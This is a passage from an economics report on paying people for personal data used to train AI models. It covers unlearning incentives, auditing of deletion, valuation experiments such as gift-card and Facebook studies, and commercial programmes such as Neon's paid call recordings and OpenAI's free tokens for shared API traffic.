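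Under the published formulas, welfare can reach at most about 4,620 if anyone deletes any data, so the uninformed procedure is within 1 per cent of the maximum in that case. If nobody deletes any data, the service avoids retraining and welfare reaches about 6,370. Neither the 7,581 nor the 7,619 is therefore possible.

The procedure still falls well short of 6,370 because of its final step. After buying what it wants, the service checks whether users would sell all their remaining records at a higher price. It asks how many records each user would sell at that price, and a user with a λ of 15 sells her last one only at a price above 10. An all-or-nothing offer would work much better, since about 0.07 per record would persuade everyone to sell the rest and the service could afford up to 0.17.

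### Paying participants to stay in federated learning

In federated learning, users' own devices do some of the work of unlearning, so a server may have to pay for that work as well as for data. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning and Unlearning* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adds such payments, which the withdrawal game described earlier did not include. An earlier version, *Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning* (2023), models training and later withdrawals as a four-stage game. The paper estimates how much accuracy the model loses when particular users leave and how many extra rounds of communication unlearning takes. Users differ in several ways that the server can't observe, so the mechanism combines these differences into a single measure and bases payments on it.

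If users are paid to stay, someone who never intended to delete anything can ask for deletion just to receive an offer. The server's operator also has to work out whose data is worth paying to keep. If the model changes a lot when a user leaves, her data may have been rare and valuable or simply wrong.

*A Truthful Incentive Scheme Based on Data Forgetting Game* (2025) rewards participants who leave more of their data in the model and adds a zero-payment rule to discourage selfish behaviour. In simulations, the scheme made the models more accurate after unlearning. *The Right to Be Forgotten Versus the Need to Be Remembered* lets users choose how strongly the model forgets their data, and offers them contracts that pay more for weaker forgetting. A user could sell part of her protection without having to decide which records to delete. But she would need to understand what a given strength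 of forgetting protects her from, which is harder to judge than a number of deleted records.

### Coordinated deletions and other people's privacy

All the welfare figures so far assume that the damage to a model depends only on how many records users delete. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) show that users who coordinate their requests, or adapt them as the model changes, can in theory affect a model more than users who act separately. In their image recognition experiments, deletions chosen using estimates of each data point's value significantly change the model's behaviour. A group of Mara's neighbours could bargain with the operator by threatening to withdraw the records it needs most.

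Deletion can also harm the privacy of people who leave their data in. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can use deletion requests to reconstruct almost all the training data, even if the service retrains perfectly after every request. The simulated markets include the privacy gained by the person who deletes their data, but not any privacy lost by others.

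### Auditing companies that promise to delete

A user can refuse payment and ask for deletion, but she can't see whether the company removes her data's influence from its model, which is called unlearning. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) note that Everalbum and Clearview AI kept personal data after people had asked for its deletion. Companies have a reason to ignore such requests, since unlearning costs money and makes the model worse. Lin and colleagues therefore model a game between a company and an auditor.

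The company chooses how much influence of the deleted data to leave in the model. Let r be this residue (written ε in the paper, but different from the ε of differential privacy used so far). For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in that set must be within a factor of e^r of the probability that retraining without the data does, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. At r = 0, the two probabilities are practically the same. The company's loss of accuracy is proportional to η²/r, where η is the share of data that people ask it to delete. More thorough deletion therefore reduces accuracy more, especially when there are many requests.

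The auditor doesn't see r and runs m inspections, each at a cost c. Each inspection misses the residue with probability e^(−r), so at least one finds it with probability

1 − e^(−m × r).

One failed inspection is enough for a fine, p, and an order to delete the data properly. If the company doesn't know how many inspections to expect, the auditor can't influence its choice of r. The auditor then does best to maximise income from fines minus the cost of inspections, which gives

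m = (1/r) × ln(p × r / c)

whenever r is above c/p, and no inspections otherwise.

With a fine of 100 and a cost of 1 per inspection, the auditor needs 32 inspections when the residue is 0.05, and catches the company 80 per cent of the time. When the residue is 0.5, it needs only 8 and catches the company 98 per cent of the time. This explains the paper's most surprising result, that the auditor may need fewer inspections when more people request deletion. The company then deletes less thoroughly, which makes its failures easier to detect. Lin and colleagues note that China has recently reduced its audits while deletion requests have grown, which fits the model but could have other causes.

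The auditor inspects less because it can collect fines more cheaply. Users are not better protected, because their data has more influence left in the trained model than before. Higher fines and more inspections make the company delete more thoroughly, but each increase achieves less than the last.

Lin and colleagues find that announcing the number of inspections in advance works better than keeping it secret, because the auditor can then deter the company as well as catch it. In their experiments, disclosure raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549 per cent and the company's by up to 75 per cent compared with an existing method. Both sides gained, but percentages this large depend heavily on how close to zero the original payoff was.

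The fine in this model has a serious flaw, because a company can owe it even when its residue is within the legal maximum. If the limit were 0.05, a company that met it exactly would still fail the 32 inspections 80 per cent of the time. A workable audit would have to test whether the residue exceeds the limit, which is harder than testing whether there is any residue.

The model also assumes that the auditor has the best possible test and that every inspection is independent. Real tests are much weaker. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds that no existing method is both accurate and widely applicable. Auditors mostly have to infer from a trained model's predictions whether it has forgotten the deleted data, but those predictions can be right while the model's internal workings still reflect that data. Running the same unreliable test 32 times may also repeat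 the same mistake.

Weak audits can also lower the price of data. If Mara thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the operator will delete her records, refusing to sell protects half as much privacy on average, and in the logarithmic model her reservation price falls by half. A company with a reputation for ignoring deletion requests could therefore buy data more cheaply than one that people trust.

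## Experiments and surveys on the price people ask for their data

In the simulated markets, each user's λ came from a range that the researchers picked. Experimenters can estimate it instead, by offering people real money for real data. (Figures without a source are fresh calculations.)

### How to get an honest price

People who name a price for their data have a reason to exaggerate, because asking for more might get them paid more. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method removes that reason. Suppose Mara would sell her location history for €10 or more. She writes down her lowest price, and a computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is above her price, she hands over the data and receives the amount offered. Otherwise she keeps the data and receives no payment.

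Her answer decides whether she sells, but not how much she gets, so if the data is worth €10 to her, she does best to write €10 whatever the computer draws. If she wrote €20 and the computer drew €14, she would miss a €4 gain. If she wrote €5 and it drew €6, she would have to sell at a €4 loss. Researchers call such a method *incentive-compatible*, and the auction in *Money Walks* was too.

Collis, Moehring and colleagues (2022), in *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data*, used the method to ask 4,149 US Facebook users how much they would accept for everything in their accounts, including private messages. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, used a simpler version with 5,028 US Facebook users, who each said yes or no to every price on a list and then typed an exact figure.

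The reward for a careful answer is small in practice. Lin and Strulov-Shlain carried out the sale for about one participant in 50, with offers of up to $95. If all offers were equally likely, someone who misstated every price by $20 would lose about 4 cents on average. Answers above $95 only ruled out a sale. In the experiment by Collis and colleagues, only 18 people had to upload their data, and 14 of them did.

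### Prices for single facts and whole accounts

Prices depend heavily on what people are selling. In *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, Tesary Lin (2021) asked 2,583 members of a US survey panel questions about themselves, then asked which answers they would share with a smartwatch maker. Each shared answer raised their chance of winning a gift card by one percentage point. *The Willingness to Sell Personal Data* (Benndorf and Normann, 2018) reports laboratory experiments in which participants could sell their contact details or Facebook data.

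| Study | What people sold | Price asked |
|---|---|---|
| Lin | One fact, such as gender or information about their children | Average of $0.14 (gender) to $2.37 (children) |
| Benndorf and Normann | Contact details or Facebook data | Average of €15 or €19, among those willing to sell |
| Lin and Strulov-Shlain | One kind of data, such as Facebook posts or a list of friends | Average of at least $54 |
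| Collis and colleagues | A whole Facebook account | Median of $750 |

Very small payments persuaded many people to share their data. In Lin's main comparison, between 29 and 50 per cent of participants shared a given fact without payment, and between 53 and 70 per cent did when the payment averaged 33 cents per fact. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, studied students choosing a digital wallet and found that people who say they care about privacy readily give up private data for a small incentive. Stanford News (2017) reports that free pizza was enough to get private data from them. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) found that people were more willing to share their X (formerly Twitter) data when offered a marketplace, at prices between $0.25 and $2, than when asked to donate it. Adding a privacy protection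 tool made no significant difference.

These results conflict less with the median of $750 than they appear to. The median participant in that experiment had used Facebook for 12 years, so $750 is about $5 for each month of data, and the data included private messages. Prices also depend on how researchers ask. A person who can name any price may ask for hundreds of dollars but may accept one dollar if that is the only offer. Prices can also be low because other people's data already reveals information about the seller, as in the models of correlated data.

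Many people set their price without knowing what companies earn from their data. Collis and colleagues told participants either that Facebook expected to earn about $400 per North American user over three years, or that users had each received $400 in a legal settlement over misuse of their data. Of those who had asked for less than $400, 53 per cent changed their price, and almost all of them raised it. People who had asked for more than $400 did not lower their price.

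The share of participants asking for less than $400 fell from 39 to 30 per cent, but many of those who left this group now asked for exactly $400. A buyer offering $399 would therefore have lost almost a quarter of its sellers, while one offering $400 would have lost only about 7 per cent.

### The gap between selling and protecting

The operator may offer to buy Mara's private data, or she may have to pay to keep the operator from using it. Standard theory predicts that she will make nearly the same choice in both cases if the final outcomes are the same.

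In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave 349 female shoppers at a mall near Pittsburgh a gift card for filling in a survey. The cards were worth $10 or $12, and the researchers could link purchases to a shopper's name only if she used a $12 card. Some shoppers received one of the cards and could swap it for the other, while others chose between the two.

| Starting position | Share choosing the anonymous $10 card |
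|---|---|
| Already had the anonymous card | 52.1% |
| Chose freely, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Chose freely, anonymous card described second | 26.7% |
| Already had the identified $12 card | 9.7% |

About half of the shoppers refused to sell their privacy for $2, but only a tenth would pay $2 to get it. The order in which the researchers described the cards also seemed to matter, though chance could more easily explain that difference (p = 0.056). The shoppers did understand the choice, since 95.7 per cent of a separate group chose the anonymous card when it was also the more valuable one.

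Acquisti and colleagues favour *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, as the explanation for the gap. A shopper who starts with privacy feels selling it as a loss, and one who starts without it feels giving up $2 as a loss. Part of the gap may also be inertia, since people tend to keep what they have, but the effort of swapping can't explain much of the gap because shoppers only had to drop one card into a bin and take another.

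This result conflicts with the deletion models, in which charging for deleted records and paying the same price for retained ones lead to the same data supply. In the mall, 48 per cent of shoppers gave up their anonymity when the researchers paid them for it, and 90 per cent went without it when they had to pay the same amount to keep it. A service that charged for deletion would probably keep far more data than those models predict from the prices people ask when they sell. There is also no single λ for calculating welfare, because the same people would appear to value privacy much more when selling their data than when paying to protect it.

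Acquisti and colleagues suggest that people who feel they have little privacy may value it less, accept offers for their data more readily and end up with even less privacy. If so, a rule that lets companies train on personal data without consent could also lower the price people ask when a company does offer to pay.

### Defaults, anchors and extra clicks

A buyer can lower the prices people ask for their data by changing the design of the form. Lin and Strulov-Shlain randomly varied the preselected answers and the range of prices listed. Some participants saw a list with "yes" already ticked, others saw "no" ticked, and the rest had to choose for themselves. The listed prices ran either from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100, although everyone could type in any figure afterwards and knew that the list did not affect the offers.

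People asked for about 20 per cent less when "yes" was ticked in advance than when "no" was, and about 31 per cent less when they saw the lower price list rather than the higher one. (The paper gives 22 and 37 per cent, but these are differences in logarithms expressed as percentages.) However, the share of answers refusing to sell at any price was also higher with the lower list, at 21.2 per cent compared with 15.5 per cent. Some people may have found the low prices insulting, or found it quicker to refuse than to work out a figure far above the list.

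The prices people asked still varied sensibly with the data requested. Whichever form they saw, they asked more for their list of friends than for their survey answers. Participants whom the researchers asked for a longer history of posts and likes also wanted more for it.

Small obstacles also influence decisions outside such experiments. In *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2026), a field experiment on cookie banners, the difficulty of making a choice affected data sharing more than users' preferences did. Browser privacy settings, which spare people dealing with each banner, improved welfare by 150 per cent more than a ban on manipulative designs did.

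### Real prices are not evenly spread

Most of the earlier simulations and examples spread λ evenly over some range. In the logarithmic model, a user asks λ × ln(d + 1) for all d of their records. If everyone has the same amount of data, prices for a whole account should therefore be spread in the same way as λ. Differences in the amount of data would have little effect on this spread, since a user with 12,000 records would ask only 8 per cent more than one with 6,000 and the same λ.

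The next table compares the prices that Collis and colleagues measured with an even spread that starts at zero and has the same median.

| Share of users who would sell | Measured price | Price with an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | $400 | $587 |
| 50% | $750 | $750 |
| 75% | $10,000 | $1,125 |

The measured prices have two peaks, one below $250 and one at $10,000 or more. Collis and colleagues interpret the very high figures as refusals. If we took them literally, a buyer who paid everyone the same price would pay about $28,500 for each additional person to go from 50 to 75 per cent of users, compared with $1,875 if prices were evenly spread.

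A profit-seeking buyer would therefore probably buy only from the cheaper group. Mehta and colleagues' finding that a uniform discount doubles the cost of the last customer's data depends on an even spread. With two peaks, the cost rises far more steeply in the gap between them, because a higher price attracts few new sellers and the buyer has to pay it to all the existing ones. Small changes in price may then have almost no effect on supply, even though the average user seems to respond to price.

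At the other end, Lin's estimates include participants with no reservation price above zero, who would share their gender or age for nothing, perhaps even gladly. The range of λ from 0.5 to 29.5 excludes them. They shared with a company they had never dealt with, so they can't have been motivated by a better service. Leaving data with a service for free may therefore be weak evidence of a person's accuracy sensitivity, θ.

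These experiments can't test the logarithmic curve, which describes how one person's loss changes as she sells more data, because nearly all of them let participants sell only a fixed package or nothing. Participants wanted more money for a longer history, which fits any curve on which selling more data causes more loss. *Money Walks*, which has separate prices for one day and six weeks of data, remains the closest test, and it suggests that each further record does not add more loss than the one before.

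### Who refuses at any price

About one in six of Benndorf and Normann's participants refused to sell their data at all, much as in *Money Walks*, and a similar share sold for €2.50 or less. In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's experiment, 18.3 per cent of answers were refusals to sell at any price.

Only 3.7 per cent of Lin and Strulov-Shlain's participants refused to sell any of the five kinds of data. Refusals for individual kinds ranged from 7 per cent for survey answers to 31.7 per cent for friends and followers. A company that let people choose what to sell could therefore get some data from almost everyone, but it would have large gaps in the most sensitive kinds. Some refusals must also be less firm than they seem, since the price list changed how many people refused.

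### How refusals bias a model

Suppose half of the customers of Mara's operator have low incomes and make 10 per cent of their trips by car. The other half have high incomes and make 70 per cent of their trips by car. The true average is 40 per cent. If half of the low-income customers sell their data at the offered price but only a quarter of the high-income ones do, two-thirds of the data comes from low-income customers. A model trained on that data would estimate the average as 30 per cent.

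The estimate would still be 30 per cent with ten times as many customers if they sold in the same proportions. The accuracy curves in the earlier sections mostly describe data that is missing at random, so they don't show this error. The operator can correct it by counting each high-income seller twice, provided it knows everyone's income. But this correction fails if the high-income customers who drive most are the ones who refuse to sell.

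Experiments confirm that cheap sellers differ from other people, but they disagree on how:

- In the experiment by Collis and colleagues, the median price was $500 for Black users and $1,000 for white users. It was $558 for women and $1,000 for men. People on low incomes asked for as little as half of what people on high incomes did.
- Lin and Strulov-Shlain also found lower prices among poorer people, as well as among younger and less educated ones. But in their sample, women asked for more than men.
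- In Lin's estimates, the people with the strongest dislike of sharing tended to be male, non-white and less wealthy. The raw choices in the same experiment, however, suggest that wealthier people were more reluctant.

A company therefore can't safely use a correction from a published study. It has to find out which of its own users refuse, and their refusal makes that difficult.

Lin's design avoids this problem by collecting everyone's answers before asking who will share them. She also distinguishes an *intrinsic* preference for privacy, which is a dislike of being known whatever follows from it, from an *instrumental* preference, which comes from expected consequences such as a higher price. To create an instrumental preference, she told some participants that the company would pay more to people who looked like good customers, meaning those with high incomes or plans to buy a digital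 device.

People who planned to buy then became more willing to reveal their plans, and the shared data overstated purchase plans, though this bias was only marginally significant (p = 0.065). The shared data on income showed no significant bias. Wealthier people had more to gain from revealing their income but also disliked revealing it more, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. An average can therefore stay accurate even when some people are more likely than others to refuse, but a company cannot rely on this.

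Designs that increase supply can worsen the bias. Lin and Strulov-Shlain found that the people who asked for the least money were also the most influenced by the price list, so a list of low prices attracts even more of the group already over-represented. By their estimate, a company should give up the design that collects the most data if it values a 10 per cent reduction in bias more than a 0.36 per cent increase in volume.

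Another remedy is to pay a small random sample enough that nearly everyone accepts. With $1,000 to spend on income data, a buyer in Lin's experiment could get about 3,000 answers at 33 cents each, from the 56 per cent of people who would share at that price. At $3.82 each, it could get only 262 answers, but from 97.5 per cent of those it asked. An estimate of the share of people earning above some amount would typically be off by up to 3 percentage points in the small sample because of chance. The small sample would still be the better choice if selective refusal distorted the large sample's estimate by more than that. This works for a survey question, but training a large language model takes far more text than such a sample could supply.

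The method of collection also affects what data people provide. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their European right of access to obtain their ChatGPT histories and donated them to researchers. Their conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average, compared with 0.4 hours for 300 heavy users in WildChat, a public collection of chats. A few very long conversations may account for much of the difference, but the donated histories would still give a model much more sustained use to learn from than WildChat would.

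### Does a better model or a public benefit increase supply?

The models in this report depend on whether people supply more data when it improves a service they use, and less when many others already contribute. None of the experiments described here varied either the accuracy of a model that participants would use or the number of other sellers. There is some evidence on a related motive, the wish to help other people.

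*Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) compared how money and appeals to public benefit affect people's willingness to share data. The researchers asked 6,325 people for their actual Amazon purchase histories, and 79.4 per cent agreed. Some participants received a small bonus, such as 20 or 50 cents, and others an explanation of why their data would be helpful. Half of each group also saw all the data they would be sharing.

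Among people who saw their data, those who read the explanation shared more often than those who got no incentive, so an appeal to the common good can increase supply. Seeing their data made people in every group more likely to share it. People who saw their data and were offered 20 cents shared more often than people who were offered 50 cents but did not see theirs. Almost four-fifths of people shared overall, though, which left limited room for any incentive to make a difference.

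Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether people care how a buyer uses their data. Collis and colleagues told 500 people that their Facebook data would be used for either research or commercial purposes, and found no significant difference in the prices they asked. Because prices vary so much between people, a sample of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. But in *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, people who could release identifiable psychological data for money were less willing to do so when they knew the recipient could profit by passing it on. UBC Sauder, the university that published an account of the experiment, describes the reduction as dramatic.

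Theory suggests that users' selfish motive to improve a model's accuracy would be very hard to detect in a large service. In the withdrawal game with 1,000 users, a user's own benefit from a more accurate model equals only 0.1 per cent of her privacy loss at the best total amount of data. If people supplied noticeably more data after hearing that it would improve the service, they would probably be acting out of concern for others or overestimating their own influence.

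Even slight concern for others would increase the supply of data. Suppose each of the 1,000 users values each other user's benefit at 1 per cent of her own. One more record helps 999 other people, so it is worth about eleven times as much to her, and the group supplies about 11,000 records instead of 1,000, which is still only 1.1 per cent of the best total. To reach half of that total, users would have to care about each other user half as much as about themselves.

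Other people's contributions could even have the opposite effect from the one in the models. If suspicion of free-riding puts people off, as Karimireddy and colleagues note, they might supply more data after hearing that many others had already contributed. An operator that announced "a million customers have shared their data" would weaken the accuracy motive but could make people more willing to do their share.

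An experiment could separate these motives by telling random groups of users different true facts about how many people have contributed and how much the next thousand contributions would improve the service. Everyone would then state a price in the usual way. *Collective Privacy Recovery* (2023) reports a related experiment on coordinated sharing, in which digital assistants weigh the quality of a service against the loss of privacy. Because software coordinates the decisions, the experiment doesn't test how people respond to each other on their own.

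Lin points out that instrumental preferences can change with the performance of a company's model and with the other data it holds, because they depend on what the company can do with data. If Mara's operator used the same records to forecast traffic and to guess what she would pay, a more accurate model would give her a better network but also more reason to worry about sharing. The models treat λ as fixed and accuracy as purely beneficial, so they would leave out this added worry.

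### What surveys can add

Surveys can cover data and products that nobody yet sells, and they can separate features that a real service bundles together. Because respondents don't have to hand over any data, surveys can also include people who would never join an experiment in which they might have to upload their private messages. But respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly or in a way that makes them look good. Benndorf and Normann's results with real money differed from those of hypothetical questionnaires.

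The difference is sometimes small. Collis and colleagues report that in *How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms?* (Prince and Wallsten, 2020), which used hypothetical choices, US respondents wanted an average of $5 a month to let Facebook share information from their Messenger texts. That is close to the $5 a month implied by the median of $750, although the two questions were about different data.

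None of the real-money experiments above bought chats with AI systems for training, so the evidence here on such chats comes mainly from surveys. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82 per cent of respondents regarded chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, though many had discussed their health, finances or legal problems with ChatGPT. Respondents also objected to companies using their chats to personalise websites, especially social media, which suggests that a more personal service would not be much of a reward for sharing this data.

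Other studies suggest that people are more willing to help train a model. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg (2026), in *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, described different research projects to participants and asked whether they would join. People were more willing if the project would use their data to train or personalise a model, and less willing if it would keep the data for longer or give more people access. In *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets* (2023), researchers interviewed blind people about adding data from an earlier study to a public AI dataset. Eleven, a majority, said they would be more open to sharing if it helped build a robot that could serve a wider public. Only four mentioned any risks before the researchers raised the subject.

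The people in these two studies were considering research, where it is natural to want to help, while those in the chatbot survey were thinking about companies and social media. Their answers could differ because of who would receive the data and for what purpose, or because different kinds of people took part.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) estimates the monetary value respondents place on features of AI assistants. Respondents chose between subscription plans with randomly varied prices and features, and the researchers calculated the change in monthly price that would offset each feature.

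| Feature | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No training on the user's conversations | $2.97 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 |

The most concerned users valued a ban on training at almost $7 and a ban on human review at more than $15. Acquisti and colleagues criticise such surveys for failing to separate what people would pay for protection from what they would accept to give it up. If the gap in the gift card experiment also applies to chats, a discount of $2.97 may be too small to persuade people whose plan already excludes training to allow it.

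The ranking is probably more reliable than the amounts, because it compares features within the same set of choices. If it holds for real purchases, a company that wants chats for training could guarantee that no person will read them. Users value that guarantee at nearly four times the payment they would need to accept training, so it could bring in more data than a modest payment. The company could not then use human reviewers to label the chats or remove personal details from them.

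## Companies that pay users for training data

AI companies get much of their users' data without paying for it separately. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information. Respondents in the survey of AI assistants valued protection from this kind of review at $11.20 a month. Business customers already have more protection, because OpenAI doesn't use data from its business products to improve its models unless the customer opts in (OpenAI, *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*). Individual users may therefore be getting a lower price partly in exchange for their conversations, but the products differ in other ways too, so the price gap doesn't measure what the conversations are worth.

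A few companies pay for data openly, in cash or credits. (Figures without a source are again fresh calculations.)

### Neon: phone calls by the minute

Neon is a US app that pays people to record their phone calls and sells the recordings to AI companies. When it launched in September 2025, it paid 15 cents a minute and recorded only the user's side of the call, according to heise's *For AI training*. If both people used Neon, the app recorded both sides and paid each of them 30 cents a minute. Neon capped earnings at $30 a day, or 100 minutes at the higher rate.

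A two-sided call therefore cost Neon four times as much as a one-sided call, for about twice as much speech. In *Too Much Data*, a second person's sale lowers the price of the first person's data because their data overlap. By contrast, each half of a conversation is worth more when the buyer also has the other half. The higher rate also gave users a reason to recruit the people they talked to.

In return, sellers gave Neon an irrevocable, exclusive licence to their recordings. They couldn't take the recordings back or sell them to anyone else, and Neon could resell them, publish them or use them for purposes other than AI training. Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025) adds that Neon could refuse requests for deletion where the law allowed. Even after a user deleted the app, Neon could still record calls she received from other users until she closed her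 account.

Soon after the launch, journalists at TechCrunch found that anyone with the app could access other users' recordings, transcripts, phone numbers and earnings. Neon shut down its servers and told users that it was adding security, but heise's *Bugging app Neon revealed everything* notes that this message didn't mention the exposed data. Engadget's *Viral app Neon vows to return* reports that users couldn't withdraw their earnings during the shutdown. The leak also threatened Neon's business, since AI companies have little reason to buy recordings that they can download for free.

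Alex Kiam, Neon's founder, later admitted that the company had never hired anyone to test its defences by attacking them. Aiello (2026), in *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?*, also reports that some transcripts seemed to come from secret recordings of in-person conversations. The other people in those conversations had not sold their data and were not paid.

Neon reopened in November 2025 after a line-by-line review of its code. It now records a call only when everyone on it is a user who has consented. By March 2026, Neon had raised over $25 million in new equity and credit, licensed more than 400,000 hours of audio to five AI labs and made over 100,000 payments to users. It was still updating its app on 14 April 2026, according to FoxData's *Mobile App Reports*.

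How much users have earned is unclear. At the 2025 rate, 400,000 hours of two-sided calls would cost Neon $14.4 million, an average of $144 per payment. If Neon counted the same hour five times when it licensed it to five labs, the figure would represent only 80,000 different hours, and the average would fall to $29. The rate may also have changed, because Neon promises payment for every minute in its App Store listing but doesn't name a price.

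Neon removes names and phone numbers from recordings before selling them, although the caller's voice remains. In its store listing, Neon promises to anonymise everything, but this applies to the data buyers receive and does not make users anonymous to Neon. The company also declares in the listing that it may link users' content and sensitive information to their identity, and may use both to track them across other companies' apps and websites.

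### Free computing for developers who share their traffic

OpenAI offers free tokens to organisations that share their traffic from its API, the connection through which their own software sends requests to a model. An eligible organisation gets up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, or a quarter as much if it is in one of the two lower usage tiers. Sharing is off by default, and only an owner of the organisation's account can turn it on.

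OpenAI pays for the tokens an organisation shares by not charging for them, up to a daily quota. Above the quota, it charges the normal price and still receives the traffic. It also bills in full any request that would take the day's total over the quota. If a developer has used 975,000 free tokens and sends a request of 30,000, she pays for all 30,000.

These rules can confuse users. In *I'm being charged for free tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained of still being charged after turning on data sharing. Another user replied that the lower tiers' allowance was 250,000 tokens a day for all the larger models together, not for each one.

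The person who accepts the offer is often not the person whose data it covers. Suppose Mara's mobile operator runs a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's API and turns on sharing. The operator gets the free tokens, and OpenAI gets what Mara typed about her unpaid bill. OpenAI makes organisations confirm that they have permission to share the data and asks them to leave out anything sensitive or confidential. The operator still decides whether to share based on its estimate of its own privacy loss rather than on Mara's λ.

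An organisation can stop sharing its traffic with OpenAI at any time, but OpenAI's terms include no way to remove earlier traffic from models already trained on it.

OpenAI launched the programme in December 2024 and planned to end it the following February. It first moved the deadline to April, then extended the programme again in *Good News! Extended*. Under the September 2026 terms, the maximum was still 11 million tokens a day, and OpenAI promised 30 days' notice before ending the offer.

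xAI, whose documentation now calls the company SpaceXSI, had a simpler offer. xAI's *Free Credits* describes a credit of $150 a month for each team that shared its API requests, provided the team had already spent at least $5. A team that joined could not leave. An organisation could, however, have several teams and enrol only some of them, which allowed it to keep confidential work in a team that didn't share. OpenAI lets organisations do the same with individual projects. In both cases the buyer probably gets the least sensitive part of the traffic, much as Mara would sell her commute before a visit to a clinic.

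The xAI offer seems to have ended, though the evidence is limited. *Free API intent page*, a third-party guide to free AI services, listed it as closed in June 2026. SpaceXSI's *Security*, updated on 10 October 2026, rules out training on API data without the customer's explicit permission and doesn't mention credits for sharing data.

SpaceXSI's customers can still pay for some kinds of protection. Keeping the processing in the United States costs 10 per cent more per token. Customers who want the company to store none of their data cannot use its discounted service for large batches of requests. These price differences may partly reflect the company's costs, so they are at best a rough guide to what the data is worth to it.

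### Filming housework for robots

Robot developers, the newest buyers, want video of people using their hands, which they can't easily find online. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes a staffing app, better known for supplying line cooks, that pays people to wear a camera while they do everyday tasks. Hadid (2026) reports in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* that people across India film their housework for the same purpose. Shao's *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026) reported in November that the startup Memories.ai had opened a platform for gig workers who film from their own point of view. Its customers include three leading AI labs.

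AITraining.jobs' *Record Videos at Home for AI* lists a one-time payment of $70 from the data company Mindrift for a set of short videos recorded at home. The offer is open to people in 18 countries.

These sellers are closer to workers than to the users in the models. The video wouldn't exist without the payment, which has to cover their time as well as their privacy. Few are likely to own the robot, so its accuracy gives them no reason to contribute. A camera in a kitchen may also record a child or a flatmate who has no part in the deal.

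### Comparing the prices

| Programme | What the seller supplies | Compensation | Payment for extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon, 2025 rate | Recorded calls | 15 or 30 cents a minute | None above $30 a day |
| OpenAI | API traffic | No charge for the shared tokens | None above the daily quota |
| xAI, apparently closed | API requests | $150 in credits a month per team | None |
| Mindrift | A set of home videos | $70 | None |

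At 150 words a minute, an hour of conversation contains roughly 12,000 tokens. Neon pays $36 an hour for a two-sided recording at the 2025 rate, or about $3,000 per million tokens. Assuming OpenAI would otherwise have charged an average of $5 per million tokens, Neon pays about 600 times as much per token.

Neon's buyers get accents, hesitations and interruptions as well as words. Some callers also talk only because Neon pays them, whereas the developer would have sent her traffic anyway. The gap therefore can't be used to estimate how much more people mind selling their voices.

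The yearly totals are closer. The xAI credits came to $1,800 a year per team. At the same assumed price, OpenAI's full allowance on larger models would be worth about $1,825 a year to an organisation that used all of it every day, but almost nothing to someone who sends few requests.

### California ties the price to the data's value

California law limits how a business can reward people for sharing data. The Civil Code, as reprinted in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), allows businesses to pay consumers and to charge them different prices, but a price difference must be reasonably related to the value of the consumer's data to the business. Consumers must also opt in before joining an incentive programme, a condition already in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021).

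The rule exists because a discount for people who share their data means that people who refuse pay more, and without a limit a company could charge so much for refusing that nobody could afford it. Prighter's *Discriminatory Practices* reprints an official example in which a bookseller stops sending coupons to a customer who has asked it to delete her data. This counts as discrimination unless the value of the coupons is reasonably related to what her data was worth to the bookseller. Under section 7080 of the California Code of Regulations, a business that can't make a good-faith estimate of the data's value can't offer the price difference.

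Such an estimate is hard for an AI company to make because one person's records barely change a large model. The regulations give the company a lot of freedom in choosing a method. Prighter's *Calculating the Value of Consumer Data* lists the permitted methods, which include the marginal value of one consumer's data, the average value, and the total value divided by the number of consumers. Other methods start from revenue, expenses or profit, and the California Code of Regulations also allows any other reliable method used in good faith. None of the named methods accounts for what the consumer loses. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) kept both sections in the regulations in force from January 2026.

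The estimated value of a person's data can vary greatly with the method used. In the earlier example, Mara's operator would lose €3 a year if she alone withdrew her data, but the combined data of all its customers was worth €69 per customer. An operator could apparently justify either figure under California's rules.

The next table adds the assumption that a customer's data is also worth €10 a year to other customers. A sale then raises welfare if her privacy loss is below €13, as long as most other customers sell.

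| Privacy loss per year | Sells for €3? | Sells for €69? | Does the sale raise welfare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| €5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| €60 | No | Yes | No |
| €100 | No | No | No |

The marginal method leaves out the customer with a loss of €5, whose data is worth buying. The average method includes her, but it also includes the customer with a loss of €60, whose data is worth far less than that to everyone else. A price of €13 would sort all four customers correctly. To set that price, the operator would have to count the benefit to other customers, which is part of the data's value to the business only if those customers pay more for a better network.

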